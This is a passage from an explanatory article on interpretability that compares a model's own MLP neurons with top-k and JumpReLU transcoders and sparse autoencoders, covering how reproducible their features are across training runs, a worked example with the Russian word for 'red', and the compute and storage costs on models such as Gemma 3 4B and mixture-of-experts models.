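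The copies are also the most reproducible part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of top-k transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those were neuron features. Many of the remaining features stayed close to their random starting weights, which helps explain why they differ between runs.

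This finding is weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred between runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the other recurring features represent, so they may reflect stable structure that no single neuron captures.

They also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to a tiny change in their input. For a full transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two responses was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with only the neuron features, but about 0.05 with only the other features. This test covers small changes at one layer, so a feature that fails it could still be a useful description of the text.

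When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three ambiguous neurons were active in one layer. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A top-k transcoder combined them into features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Google's Gemma Scope transcoder had a feature that copied the first neuron and so also responded to both "red" and "transparent".

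### Choosing a method and paying for it

It makes sense to start with a model's own neurons when explaining a model that people already use. They need no dictionary, so they leave no reconstruction error, and a researcher can trace an answer with one backward pass. They are least reliable for weak activations, early layers and narrow concepts such as word pairs, where a transcoder is more likely to have a dedicated feature. An SAE can also describe the hidden state, which accumulates the output of many layers and has no neurons of its own. Retraining with top-k would not explain the original model, because the new one might work differently.

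Top-k training is better suited to testing interpretability methods because it provides units to check them against. It could also suit a developer who wants a model with clearer units from the start and accepts lower quality or a higher training cost.

Training dictionaries for a small model takes little compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about three hours on one H200 GPU to train a transcoder for one layer, which comes to about 100 hours for the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. But with 262,144 features per layer, the full set would have about 46 billion parameters to store, more than ten times as many as the model. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, so even 16 million units may be far too few for a frontier model.

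The two approaches may lose similar amounts of performance, measured in training compute. A GPT-4 whose activations pass through the SAE performs like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer of Mack and colleagues needed about eight times as much training compute as a comparable dense model. However, the SAE's loss comes from a single layer, while the ParityTransformer has a sparse step in every layer. The SAE also affects only the copy that researchers study, so users still get the original GPT-4 at full quality. With top-k training, the developer must spend all the extra compute before anyone can use the model, and no one has yet measured how much that would be at frontier scale.

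Using neurons directly is more attractive in mixture-of-experts models, which include most open frontier models. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B already has 131,584 neurons, half the number of features in a typical transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on such a layer, its features copied only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models, though their own experiments on these models are preliminary.
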